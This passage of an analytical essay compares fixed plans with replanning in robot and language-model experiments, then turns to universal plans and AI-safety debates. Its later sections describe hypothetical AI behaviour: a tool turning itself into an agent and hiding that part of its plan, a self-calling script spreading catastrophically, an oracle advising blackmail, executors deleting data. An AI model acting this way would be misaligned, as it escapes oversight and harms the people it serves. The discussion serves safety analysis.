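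The arm attempted each of 57 tasks once in each condition. It succeeded on 20 tasks with rewriting (35.1%, 95% interval 24.0% to 48.1%) and on 2 without it (3.5%, 95% interval 1.0% to 11.9%).

In the written-once condition, which Naouali and colleagues call open-loop, the simulator ran the program at every step with updated positions for the arm and the objects. The program could react to these positions, which made it a conditional plan. The experiment removed replanning but kept the rest of the feedback, so it doesn't measure how a fixed list of movements would have done.

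The benefit came largely from second attempts. The arm missed at least one grasp in 55 of 75 logged pick-and-place episodes with rewriting. In 15 of those 55, it later picked up the object, typically three rewrites after the miss. In one episode, the model's new code included a note that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough, and the code aimed lower. Naouali and colleagues put the recovery rate without rewriting at zero "by construction". That seems too strong, because a program could check whether the object has risen and try again without being rewritten, though GPT-5.5 evidently seldom wrote one that did so successfully.

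The gap may also be exaggerated. In the prompt printed in the paper, the model is told to write code for only the next phase of the task, and each worked example covers a single phase. If the model got the same instructions when it wrote only one program, it may often have written a program that wasn't meant to finish the task. According to the paper, the intervals for the two conditions don't overlap in any family of tasks, but they do overlap in the two smaller families, which have 10 and 17 tasks. The pooled result is more reliable than the results for individual families.

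### Pushing a block

In *VLCP*, the model either rewrote its code every 50 steps or never did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the interval more finely in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*. Their simulated pusher had 35 steps to slide a T-shaped block onto a target. At each replan, the controller used a learned model to predict the results of 32 candidate movement sequences, then searched a second time around the best ones. It carried out the start of the winning sequence before planning again. Zhang and colleagues trained ten versions of the model and ran each on the same 64 tasks. They also ran the controller with the simulator in place of the learned model to make its predictions exact.

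| Replanning interval | Tasks completed with the learned model (mean of ten) | Tasks completed with exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 33.7 | 60 |
| Every 2 steps | 29.4 | 51 |
| Every 3 steps | 21.4 | 43 |
| Every 4 steps | 16.8 | 42 |
| Every 6 steps | 12.9 | 24 |

With the learned model, replanning at every step completed 16.9 more tasks than replanning at every fourth step (95% interval 11.6 to 22.2), and it did better in all ten versions.

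When they replanned less often, the controller with exact predictions lost about as many tasks as the one with the learned model, so correcting the model's mistakes is probably not the main benefit of frequent replanning. In theory, feedback should add nothing when predictions are exact and the simulator has no noise, but this assumes that the planner finds the best plan. This planner tried a small number of sequences and chose only six actions ahead. Each replan gave it another search and let it look a little further into the task.

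Zhang and colleagues then gave the controller that replanned every four steps about as much computation per step as the one that replanned every step. When it used the extra computation to run eight rounds of search instead of two, it completed 34.2 tasks, which was indistinguishable from the result of replanning at every step (difference +0.5, interval −5.5 to +6.7). When it used the computation to try more candidates in two rounds, it completed only 23.5. The eight-round comparison wasn't in their written plan, and they never tried eight rounds at every step, so frequent replanning might still improve a thorough search. Even so, a planner that searches more thoroughly before acting probably needs much less replanning when nothing unexpected happens.

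### Choosing when to replan

A planner that can't run at every step could replan only when a new plan would help most. Zhang and colleagues tested four rules for deciding when to replan, such as when a pushed block had strayed from its predicted position or when the pusher was about to touch it. They compared each rule with a controller that replanned equally often but at random times. At the settings chosen in advance, no rule completed clearly more tasks than random timing. At more sensitive settings, some did, by up to 4.9 tasks out of 64.

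As a further control, they ran each task with the replanning schedule that the rule had produced on a different task. This kept the pattern of replans but removed any connection with what the block was doing. No rule completed clearly more tasks than its schedules did when applied to other tasks. The rules' advantage probably came mostly from their tendency to replan often in the first ten steps, when the outcome of most tasks was decided.

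Good timing seems to matter more when the planner works with someone else. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reports on a language-model agent that replans when its partner does something unexpected. The agent usually replanned only a few times per episode and earned about as much reward as agents that replanned, often dozens of times, on a timer or in response to simpler cues. A partner can disrupt a plan at any moment, whereas nothing disturbed the block in Zhang's simulator and the pushing tasks were all rather similar.

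### Language models as robot planners

In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds when a language model writes the plan. The model listed objects to pick up and coordinates for placing them, and a separate motion planner moved the arm and rejected movements that would cause a collision. The tasks also had rules about order. For example, the red box had to go into the basket before the grey one. Wang and colleagues tested three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) on four tasks, running each of the 12 combinations from 50 random starting layouts.

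The open-loop planner wrote one plan. The closed-loop planners started from that plan and replanned whenever an action failed. They also replanned after a set number of actions, which was the number needed for the whole task, half that number, or two actions. The planner with the first setting in effect replanned only after a failure.

When the robot replanned only after failures, it put all the objects in place more often in all 12 combinations, by 21.7 percentage points on average, and seven of the gains were statistically significant. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so most of the gain probably came from correcting the model's own badly chosen coordinates. The robot didn't get clearly better at following the rules about order, which is unsurprising because putting the grey box in too early doesn't make any action fail and so doesn't trigger a replan.

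The effect of replanning more often varied a good deal. These are the shares of trials in which the robot placed every object and obeyed every rule, for four of the combinations:

| Model and task | Open loop | Only after failures | Half the task | Every two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, sorting fruit from other objects | 24% | 65% | 77% | 90% |
| Gemini, making a fruit salad | 24% | 26% | 64% | 74% |
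| GPT-4.1-mini, sorting fruit from other objects | 8% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Llama, packing coloured boxes | 71% | 80% | 66% | 31% |

Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the interval doesn't matter much. They may be underestimating its effect, because the same interval would be unlikely to give the best result so often by chance. But the planners that replanned more often were also allowed more model calls, so some of the benefit may come from having more attempts.

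Replanning clearly harmed Llama's results on the box task. A replan can fix a bad plan, but it can also spoil a good one. Wang and colleagues reduced this danger by showing the model its previous plan and which actions had worked. Without this information, completion fell in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2 points in those 21. Also without this information, Llama never finished packing the boxes when it replanned every two actions.

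*DynaHarness* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 800 episodes per condition, in which a small language model chose skills such as grasping or pushing for a simulated robot. Replanning between skills made almost no difference. A frozen sequence of skills succeeded in 63.8% of episodes, and choosing the next skill after each one finished succeeded in 63.9%. The full system reached 74.0%. It checked progress twice a second during each skill and could stop the skill, substitute another or ask for a new plan. Evidently, the useful information arrived while a skill was running, so a planner that ran only between skills would miss it. However, the full system also used the benchmark's own success test to tell when a task was complete, and a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have that test.

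### Acting one step at a time

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison without a robot. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 problems from Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it made one move at a time in a simulator, which showed it the resulting stacks, and it could start again at any time. Both conditions had a limit of three minutes per problem.

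The model solved 65 problems by writing complete plans and 68 by moving step by step. Göbel and colleagues ran each problem only once per condition, so the difference of three could easily be luck. Moving step by step used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically, solved 87 problems.

The model still got some feedback when it wrote complete plans. A program checked each plan, and if it was wrong, the model started again from scratch without being told what the mistake was. The problems it solved took a median of two attempts. The check reliably showed the model's operators whether the whole plan worked. When the model acted step by step, it was told only that each move was legal and had to assess its own progress. It abandoned six problems as impossible, including four it had solved by writing complete plans. Göbel and colleagues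 suspect that coding agents benefit more from acting in a loop because a failed test gives them objective information about where the fault is.

All four models tested in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026), did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote complete plans. The 40 test problems were all solvable and included moving parcels, assigning web traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. GPT-4o did best in both conditions, solving 77.5% of the problems when it wrote complete plans (95% interval 65% to 90%) and 40.0% when it acted (25% to 55%).

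Gwern argues that an agent can always match a tool. The agents in these tests could have done so by writing a complete plan and then carrying it out, but they did worse. They rechecked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised checking when unsure. About two thirds of their attempts on solvable problems ended with an action that the rules didn't allow.

Under the test's rules, one disallowed action ended the attempt, so the agents could use feedback to avoid a mistake but not to recover from one. In *VLCP*, recovering from mistakes helped most. The 2024-era models also lacked the long reasoning that newer models learn in training, so the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to current agents.

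Experiments with web agents give mixed results. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports that agents with fixed plans were more consistent than an agent that kept updating its plan. The updating agent often got stuck in loops, lost track of its progress or marked subtasks as done too early. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), replanning raised success on a set of web tasks by 10.31 percentage points to 53.94%, but the planner that could replan had also received extra training data. Web agents seem to benefit from replanning once they have seen the site. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), one round of replanning after exploration led agents to complete substantially more of their subgoals, even though the new plans were less similar to human-written ones.

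### Robots that act briefly without looking

Many recent robot policies learn by imitating people. In a method called action chunking, such a policy predicts a short sequence of movements from the latest camera images, and the robot carries out some of them before it looks again. The robot therefore runs open-loop for a fraction of a second or a few seconds at a time. Experiments on how long it should go without looking seem to contradict each other.

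*Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) reports that the standard policy's average success rate over 40 simulated tasks was 75.9% when it received a new observation before every action, 71.0% when it received one every 25 actions and 53.9% when it received one every 50. In *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), by contrast, a robot succeeded from 16.0% of 200 starting positions when it received a new observation every two actions (95% interval 11.6% to 21.7%), and from 40.0% when it received one every 15.

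*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation for why replanning more often can hurt a robot's performance. Policies trained to imitate people usually receive only the last one or two camera frames, but the people remember what they were doing. Suppose a person pauses briefly before lifting a cup. A policy that receives two nearly identical frames has no way to determine whether the pause has just begun or should be over, so it may keep pausing. If it executes a whole sequence of actions before replanning, it completes the movement.

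Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the human-like demonstrations with ones in which each action depended only on the current scene. The advantage of long sequences then largely disappeared, and the policy did best when it observed the scene before every action. The advantage also disappeared when they kept the original kind of demonstration but gave the policy a long enough memory. Policies with enough memory also did best when they reacted to every new observation. So acting without new observations had helped mainly because it compensated for a weakness in the policy.

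For policies without that memory, an intermediate interval is often best, as *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found, but the best interval depends heavily on the task. *PACE* (2026) describes tests of every interval from 1 to 50 actions on six tasks, with 300 episodes for each. The best interval was 8 actions for stacking two bowls and 37 for emptying a bin.

### Noise, model error, horizon and recovery

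Random failures are the simplest reason for a fixed plan to be brittle. *AEROS* (2026) made a robot's alignment step fail 30% of the time. Over 100 trials, a fixed plan succeeded 70% of the time (95% interval 60.5% to 78.2%). Replanning after each step succeeded every time (96.4% to 100%) and took 0.7 extra steps on average. The 30-point gap is the failure rate that the experimenters chose, and with a rate of 5% the fixed plan would probably have looked quite robust.

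Replanning is less effective against errors in the planner's model. Zhang and colleagues trained their pushing controller on a table where the block stopped almost as soon as the pusher did, then made the table gradually more slippery. Even when it replanned at every step, the controller completed only 23.0 tasks after the smallest change, down from 33.7, and 4.0 after the fourth. With exact predictions, it still completed 44 after the fourth change. On the original table, replanning at every step completed 16.9 more tasks than replanning every four steps. This advantage shrank to 8.2 after the smallest change and roughly to zero after larger ones, partly because so few tasks were completed under either schedule. Observing the block gives the controller its current position, but the controller still mispredicts where the next push will send it.

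How long an agent goes without replanning matters because errors accumulate. The *SmolVLA* policy lost 4.9 points when it observed its surroundings every 25 actions instead of every action, and another 17.1 when it observed them every 50. In *PilotRL* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar effect over far fewer steps. Its success rate on a set of navigation and object tasks was 14.96% lower when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. However, it had trained with an update at every step, so it may have been unprepared for less frequent updates.

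Finally, feedback about a mistake is useful only if the executor can still correct it. A robot can reach again for a pudding that is still on the table, but in 40 of the 55 episodes with a missed grasp, the arm in *VLCP* ran out of time before it lifted the object. An agent that moves a database can copy the data again after a failed attempt, but noticing the error doesn't help if it has deleted the only good copy.

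### Stronger planners

These experiments can't show whether better planners will need less replanning. A better planner would choose better coordinates and make fewer illegal moves, so its fixed plans would fail less often. But it would also make better use of feedback. In the 2023 household games, GPT-4 gained from the same loop in which weaker models did poorly, and Naouali and colleagues found that small open models couldn't replan effectively at all. The gap between fixed plans and replanning could therefore shrink or grow as models improve.

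Most of the language models in these tests were small or old by late 2026. GPT-5.5, the strongest, completed only 2 of 57 tasks when it wrote its code once, so capability alone had not yet removed the need to replan. The tasks were also short, and nearly all took place in simulators where little happened unless the robot caused it. These tests are a poor guide to projects that last for weeks and involve other people.

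## Plans with branches and plans that call the planner again

In some of the robot experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote its program only once, but the program read the positions of the arm and the objects at every step. A planner can therefore finish before execution starts and still produce a closed-loop plan, so in principle it doesn't have to lose anything by planning first.

### Choosing every move at the start

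This result comes from game theory. According to the website History of Information, John von Neumann introduced the general concept of a *strategy* in a 1928 paper, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944. A strategy gives a move for every situation in which the player might have to choose, including those that never arise. Game theorists can therefore treat a whole game of chess or poker as a single choice that each player makes at the start, even though players seem to decide each move in response to what the others have done. They call this the game's normal form.

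Suppose an agent chooses the action π(h) after observing the history h. Before execution starts, a planner can work out π(h) for every possible h and write the results in a table. An executor that looks up each history as it occurs then does exactly what the agent would have done. This equivalence also holds for players who randomise, as long as they remember what they have seen and done.

For a branching plan to match an agent, the executor has to make the same observations as the agent, and the planner has to work out in advance what to do after every possible sequence of observations. If both conditions hold, the plan can recover from failures, work around people who interfere, and do anything else the agent could. Knowing that a system only follows a plan written in advance therefore does not let us rule out any of these behaviours.

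### How long a complete plan is

The difficulty is the size of the table. Suppose a job takes ten steps and the executor can make any of four observations after each one. The planner makes one decision for the first step, four for the second, 16 for the third, and so on:

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = (4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 349,525.

An agent that chooses each action as it goes makes only ten decisions, because only ten of the table's entries apply to any one run. With twenty steps, the agent makes twenty decisions, but the table has about 367 billion entries.

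Yudkowsky used this difficulty in a 2021 discussion with Ngo about whether an AI could follow rules instead of pursuing outcomes. He argued that a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rule book that worked as well as a general intelligence would need a "physically unmanageable" number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Tallinn commented that people often prefer each other to follow rules anyway, and happily accept some loss of competence, because rule-followers are easier to reason about. A company that approves a script with branches similarly gives up some competence for behaviour that is easier to reason about.

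Many tables have a much shorter description, though. If the right action depends only on the step number and the latest observation, the ten-step plan needs 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 decisions. A program with loops and tests can be shorter still. Suppose the four observations are "done", "busy", "disconnected" and "disk full":

```
i = 0
while i < len(commands):
    result = run(commands[i])
    if result == "done":
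        i = i + 1
    elif result == "busy":
        wait()
    elif result == "disconnected":
        reconnect()
    elif result == "disk full":
        clear_temporary_files()
```

If the executor stops after ten attempts, these lines determine what it does in all 349,525 cases. Without that limit, they cover infinitely many cases. The program is short because the right response to a lost connection is the same whatever happened earlier. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about how many real tasks are like this.

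### Universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner could write such programs automatically. The user gives the planner a goal but no starting state, so it can't commit to one course of events. It specifies a reaction for each kind of situation it anticipates, including sabotage, and identifies what the robot has to monitor at each moment. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. In his thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), he compared plans of this kind to the programs that control industrial processes.

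Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), called this an "(almost) universally bad idea". He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, and then counted such functions. A robot with n independent yes/no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. A circuit of g logic gates can store such a plan, but there are at most

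16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits of that size, because each gate is one of 16 types and each of the 2g + 1 connections comes from one of the gates or sensors. There are far too few small circuits to go round, so nearly every plan needs a large one. Setting the two counts equal gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this argument applies to arbitrary functions, so it would equally show that nobody can build a vision system, because images have too many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Chapman took one of Ginsberg's own examples of a hard problem, stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman's program, Blockhead, solved a version with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a control circuit of 152 gates.

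Blockhead manages this by keeping only a few markers on its image of the blocks: one on the block it has to copy next, one on another block with the same letter, and one on the top of the pile that contains this second block. If the last two markers coincide, the second block is free to move. Otherwise, Blockhead puts the top block of the pile on the table and checks again. It never records which blocks were in the way, so it treats an enormous number of arrangements as the same situation.

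The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds blocks by their letters and, in Chapman's implementation, reads their positions directly from the simulator. Ginsberg had already objected to a solution by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that used special sensors to report how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman's markers are much more general than those sensors, and he seems to win the argument about this example. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later found a similar reduction in size for universal plans. With N blocks, the number of states grows roughly as N^N but the plan size only as N³, because a rule can refer to "any block that is in the way" instead of naming each one. For ten blocks, N^N is ten billion and N³ is a thousand.

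Ginsberg's case is stronger for another example, which he borrowed from Schoppers. Someone is trying to stack two blocks, but whenever he fetches the second, a baby moves the first. After this has happened twice, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on many things, including whose baby it is. Blockhead could ignore the junk on top of a block, but here it's hard to say in advance what can be ignored. People still cope, and Ginsberg thought they do it by "figuring out what to do". If so, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may itself be a planner.

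The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stores of answers that a planner has worked out beforehand, which use more memory so that the robot can respond faster. Ginsberg didn't object to planning for every reasonably likely contingency, or even vaguely likely ones. When something less likely happens, he wrote, the robot must either replan or accept the limits of the plan it has. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, thought the two sides agreed on a distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store answers for only some.

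A plan written as a table of situations and actions needs something to do when the table has no answer. Nilsson made "plan" one of the actions in the table, as a call-back step that runs the planner again. Ginsberg noted that conventional planning fits the same scheme, as a table in which every entry is to think about the situation and decide what to do next. The agent loop is also such a table, so a universal plan can be turned into an agent loop by replacing its entries with that instruction one at a time.

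### Where open-ended choice returns

In the database move, the important entry is the one for Saturday night, when the forgotten reporting job has added new rows and the two copies still differ after the second load. The planner could have written any of four kinds of step for this situation:

| Kind of step | What the script does if the copies still differ |
|---|---|
| Branch on data | Points the shop back at the old server |
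| Loop until a condition holds | Repeats the export and the load until the copies match |
| Call-back step | Sends the logs to the planner and runs the commands that come back |
| Step that starts a new planner | Gives a new agent access to both servers and tells it to finish the move |

When a plan has branches, every command that could run is already in the script on Friday. Even seven yes/no tests allow at most 128 routes through the script, few enough for an administrator to follow each one. *Planning for Contingencies*, which describes a planner called Cassandra, lists the work that branches require beyond that of a fixed plan. The planner has to anticipate uncertain outcomes, recognise which ones threaten the goal, make a plan for each, and schedule actions that detect which one has occurred. A branch still leaves a decision for the weekend because the planner lacks the information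 to make it earlier, as *Representing Decisions* explains. But the executor only has to choose between options that the planner has already written down.

A loop also uses only commands from the script, but nobody knows on Friday how often they will run. The reporting job keeps adding rows, so the copies may never match and the shop could still be offline on Monday. A limit of three attempts would prevent that. A loop that deletes the largest file on the disk until the load fits is more dangerous. The administrator has approved its only command, but the contents of the disk determine which files it deletes, and one of them may hold last year's invoices. A loop can also search, for example by trying different settings and keeping the fastest. A long enough program with loops can contain a complete planner, so a script can make open-ended choices even if calls to a model are banned. All of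 its code can at least be read, but that doesn't mean anyone can check it.

The effect of a call-back step depends on which answers the executor accepts. If the model can reply only "retry", "restore" or "stop", the step is a branch. Its test is hard to inspect, but all three outcomes were already in the script on Friday. If the executor runs whatever comes back, the model can do anything that the executor's permissions allow. In the database script, the model might then stop the reporting job, as the company would want, or delete the rows that the job had added.

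The last kind of step starts a new agent that chooses a command, sees the result and chooses again, rather than returning control after one answer. It could start further agents, or leave a scheduled job running after the script has ended. An administrator who reads the whole script learns only what instruction and permissions the agent will get.

Testing may not reveal either of the last two kinds. If the company rehearses the move on five quiet weekends, the copies match each time and the script never calls a model. The rehearsals would be good evidence about the seven commands, but not about the commands a model might write when the copies don't match.

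### One move at a time

Chess is well suited to plans that call the planner again. Ginsberg describes a player who attacks the opponent's queen because she expects it to move and can see a checkmate after that. If the queen stays, she can capture it and work out the rest later. A universal plan would have to cover every reply in full detail, good or bad, and two positions that differ by one square may need very different moves. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, the plan needs 30 entries for the player's second move, 900 for the third and more than 24 million for the sixth.

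One reader of Raemon's 2022 post about ranked lists of plans asked what an oracle should tell someone who wants to beat a grandmaster at chess. The full tree of moves is too large to write down, so the sensible answer would be to open with the queen's pawn, look at the board, and ask for another plan. This is a complete three-step plan, but it is also equivalent to a program that calls the planner again after every move, with a person carrying out the loop. The reader wondered whether oracles should be allowed to give plans that refer back to themselves.

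Forbidding repeated calls to an oracle would make it nearly useless for chess. People can allow these calls but require each answer to be a legal move, so that the loop can only play chess. One reader imagined an oracle that could recommend anything and looked for the plan most likely to work. Since the player might blunder or have a heart attack, the oracle would suggest first asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the player knew about his affair, and would lose as gracefully as he could.

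Ngo replied that a more agentic system might well do better, but that a less agentic one can still do a task very well, so selecting for good performance needn't produce the more agentic kind. This seems right for chess, but a system asked to run a company for a year is harder to restrict, because nobody can list all the actions it is allowed to take.

### Does the best plan use the AI?

The chess plan contains a call to the planner because a person found that convenient. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that planners will tend to produce such plans by themselves. His argument has three premises:

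1. A tool has to find the best plan for a goal, using only the resources of the person who controls it.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
3. The tool is itself one of those resources, and an exceptionally effective one.

He concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so directly, for example by having the software copied into an agent, or by arranging for people to consult the tool often and always take its advice. Depending on its preferences, the tool might also have a reason to hide this part of the plan.

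One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that never stopped. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends only the tool's own calculation, and that the suggested plan can still turn the tool into an agent. But the commenter was describing a stopping point in the goal itself. That rules out an agent that makes paperclips forever, but allows one that takes over a factory, makes a million and then shuts down.

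Another commenter thought that the tool would first need to model itself. Otherwise it couldn't count itself as a resource, and might just as easily propose a plan that destroyed it. This objection was stronger when most tools resembled Google Maps, because language models are trained on a lot of text about what language models can do. A third commenter objected that Armstrong's scenario was too vague to learn from, and thought that future tools might well develop from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong replied that the claim is certainly true in a toy example, and that finding how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

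The third premise is doubtful for easy jobs. On a quiet weekend, a planner that considers cost or risk would choose the seven commands over a script that contains an agent. The premise is much more plausible when many things could go wrong. Ginsberg's counting argument also supports it: a plan that covers everything may be too long to write, so the best plan of a manageable length leaves the rest to something that can think during execution. This is why the script with a call-back step beats the script with branches on a bad weekend. Neither argument shows that the best plan would give the AI lasting control, because a call-back step that chooses between three options may be enough.

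### A script that calls the model

Armstrong's tool searches for the best plan. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac tried to show in 2022 that even this isn't necessary. In the story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a developer has built a model that only predicts text. It has no goals of its own and no memory from one call to the next, and each call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it replies with a short shell script that does three things:

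- It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
- For each idea, it asks the model for code that would put the idea into practice.
- It runs that code.

The script is a crude agent, although the model that wrote it isn't trying to become one. Writing it only required recognising that models can write simple programs and that calling a model repeatedly is an effective way to get things done. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, which puts dangerous methods within reach, and that agents are among the most effective of these methods.

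The developer reads the script and doesn't run it. If it had run, Veedrac writes, it might have crashed or sent thousands of emails. In the worst case, one call detects that the others are badly coordinated and writes code to track them, later calls improve that code, and the growing tree of programs spreads across the local computers until it kills everyone.

The first part of the story has held up well. A year later, AutoGPT's users were deliberately running something very similar, and code that calls a model is now an ordinary answer to a programming question. The worst case needs much stronger assumptions, since models that can think for only ten seconds at a time would have to write reliable programs that rewrite one another. Even the script in the story wouldn't work as printed. It calls the model with a command that the model made up, and a misspelt variable name would leave every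 idea blank. The failures of AutoGPT and BabyAGI are some evidence against a runaway process, but only for the models of 2023.

The danger also depends on whether the developer refuses to run the code. Veedrac grants that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run. Without such an agent, the danger requires someone who runs code without understanding it, or an executor that runs everything automatically.

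### Limits on the steps a plan may contain

Both arguments assume that the planner can choose from all possible plans. Suppose instead that the executor accepts only plans from a restricted set R. The planner then looks for

max_{x ∈ R} E[U | someone carries out x],

and if no plan in R can call a model, the best one can't either, however useful a call would be.

The restriction has to list the steps a plan may contain, because a ban on one kind of step leaves every similar step available. In Veedrac's story, the developer tells the model that it may not call itself, and the model immediately recommends getting another model and giving it the same sort of request. A list of permitted steps excludes all such alternatives unless somebody adds them. An executor that accepts only the seven database commands, with tests on their results, can't run Veedrac's script at all. Some deployed systems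 restrict the plan language in roughly this way.

A list of permitted steps fails if one entry is general enough to permit any other action. "Run this shell command" obviously is, and "send this email" may be, if the recipient does whatever it asks. Veedrac adds that a model restricted to advice could still help its developer invent something catastrophic, and the list wouldn't prevent this because people would carry out the advice themselves.

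The restriction also has a drawback, because the planner can't write a branch for a problem it didn't foresee, such as the reporting job. With only the permitted steps, the script points the shop back at the old server, and on Monday an administrator has to find out why.

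## How detailed a plan is and what the executor decides

A list of permitted steps restricts a plan only if each step leaves the executor little to decide. "Run the load command" and "get the data onto the new server" could both be step four of the database script, but the second leaves the executor to make most of the decisions about how to do it. A plan's granularity depends on the executor's discretion, meaning how many such decisions the plan leaves open.

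### One step at three levels

Step four loads the exported data on the new server. The planner could write it as a goal, a procedure or exact commands:

| Level | What the plan contains | What the executor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get the customer data into the new database." | The method, what counts as finished, and what to do if something goes wrong |
| Procedure | "Create an empty database, load Friday's export into it, and stop if there is an error." | Which program and settings to use, which file is Friday's export, and whether a warning counts as an error |
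| Exact commands | `createdb --host=newdb shop`, then `pg_restore --exit-on-error --host=newdb --dbname=shop shop.dump` | Nothing that should affect what ends up in the database |

None of these versions includes instructions for a full disk, but they lead to different results if the disk fills. With the exact commands, the load stops with an error message. With the procedure, a sensible executor also stops. With the goal, a language model might delete temporary files or last year's invoices to make room. Although the planner wrote all three versions on Friday, the goal lets the executor do nearly anything an agent loop could do during that step.

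Let D(x) be the set of command sequences that would count as carrying out plan x, and let V(d) be the value of the result of sequence d. If the planner adds detail to x and gets x′, then D(x′) is a subset of D(x), so

min_{D(x)} V ≤ min_{D(x′)} V ≤ max_{D(x′)} V ≤ max_{D(x)} V.

Adding detail to a plan can rule out the executor's best choices as well as its worst. An expert administrator given only the goal might notice the forgotten reporting job and stop it, which the exact commands don't allow. More detail is therefore most useful when the executor is less reliable than the planner. The size of D(x) is a poor measure of how much discretion matters, because a thousand sequences that differ only in the names of temporary files are less worrying than two sequences, one of which deletes the invoices.

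### A plan that leaves everything open

Yudkowsky's one-line program from the 2021 debate is an extreme case. It prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" and stops. The plan is harmless because Richard Ngo would have to do all the hard thinking himself.

Ngo had hoped for something less extreme, a planner trained so that only the broad outline of each plan got through. He thought of a plan as partly cooperative and partly adversarial toward the people who carry it out, and hoped that a short, high-level description would leave little room for manipulation. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. He also asked why people hadn't already thought of a short plan for saving the world if they were able to follow one. He argued that to find a plan that was good enough, the planner would have to understand a great deal about the world, which would make the planner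 dangerous.

The one-line program is harmless only because of who reads its output. A very capable AI agent with internet access might do something drastic if it received the same sentence. A vague plan moves the search from the planner to the executor, so it improves safety only if the executor is safer than the planner. Deployed systems use executors ranging from simple scripts to other language models.

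One reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's question is that some short messages are hard to find but easy to use. Suppose a planner tells chemists which of 1,024 compounds to test next. Its message carries only ten bits, and the chemists already know how to do the rest. The planner could still pick a harmful compound, but it couldn't hide an elaborate scheme in a message that short.

Keeping the plan short gives much weaker protection on its own. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word messages. Even a single bit can do great damage if it answers a question such as whether to launch a missile. Limiting the output also doesn't limit the search inside the planner, where Yudkowsky located the danger.

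Ngo's hope is most plausible when people mainly need a direction and can supply the details. An administrator who is told to load the data and look for jobs still writing to the old server can do the rest. To get the invoices deleted, a plan this short would have to include a fairly open instruction to delete them. Short plans don't work for Yudkowsky's molecular machines, because people can't supply the DNA sequences. The plan would have to include them, and hardly anyone could check it.

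### Plans as programs and plans as resources

AI researchers argued about the executor's share of the work long before language models. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrast two views of plans. On one view, a plan is a program, and "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". The executor performs each basic action and checks only the conditions the planner told it to check. It doesn't fill gaps or rearrange steps, and if it gets into trouble, it returns control to the planner.

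The scheduler in the database move is an executor of this kind, but Agre and Chapman doubt that such executors can manage most real activity, because the planner would have to spell out too much. The planner could use a library of ready-made subplans, each guaranteed to achieve a certain result, but it's hard to write one that works in all circumstances. The executor also has to work out which objects the plan refers to. This is easy if everything carries a bar code, but not for luggage at an airport or cars in a car park. File names and server addresses identify things much as bar codes do, which is one reason fixed scripts work so well on computers.

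Agre and Chapman prefer to view a plan as a form of communication, which a capable actor uses as one resource among several when deciding what to do. They tested this informally by giving three people directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were a single sentence ending "take the first right and it'll be on your left". They left out a detour around a fence and the fact that Essex Street had no sign near the junction, and they relied on people not to mistake a driveway for the first right. All three found the station. Three people on one route can't show that most plans work this way, but the example shows how much a planner can leave out when the executor knows what streets are like.

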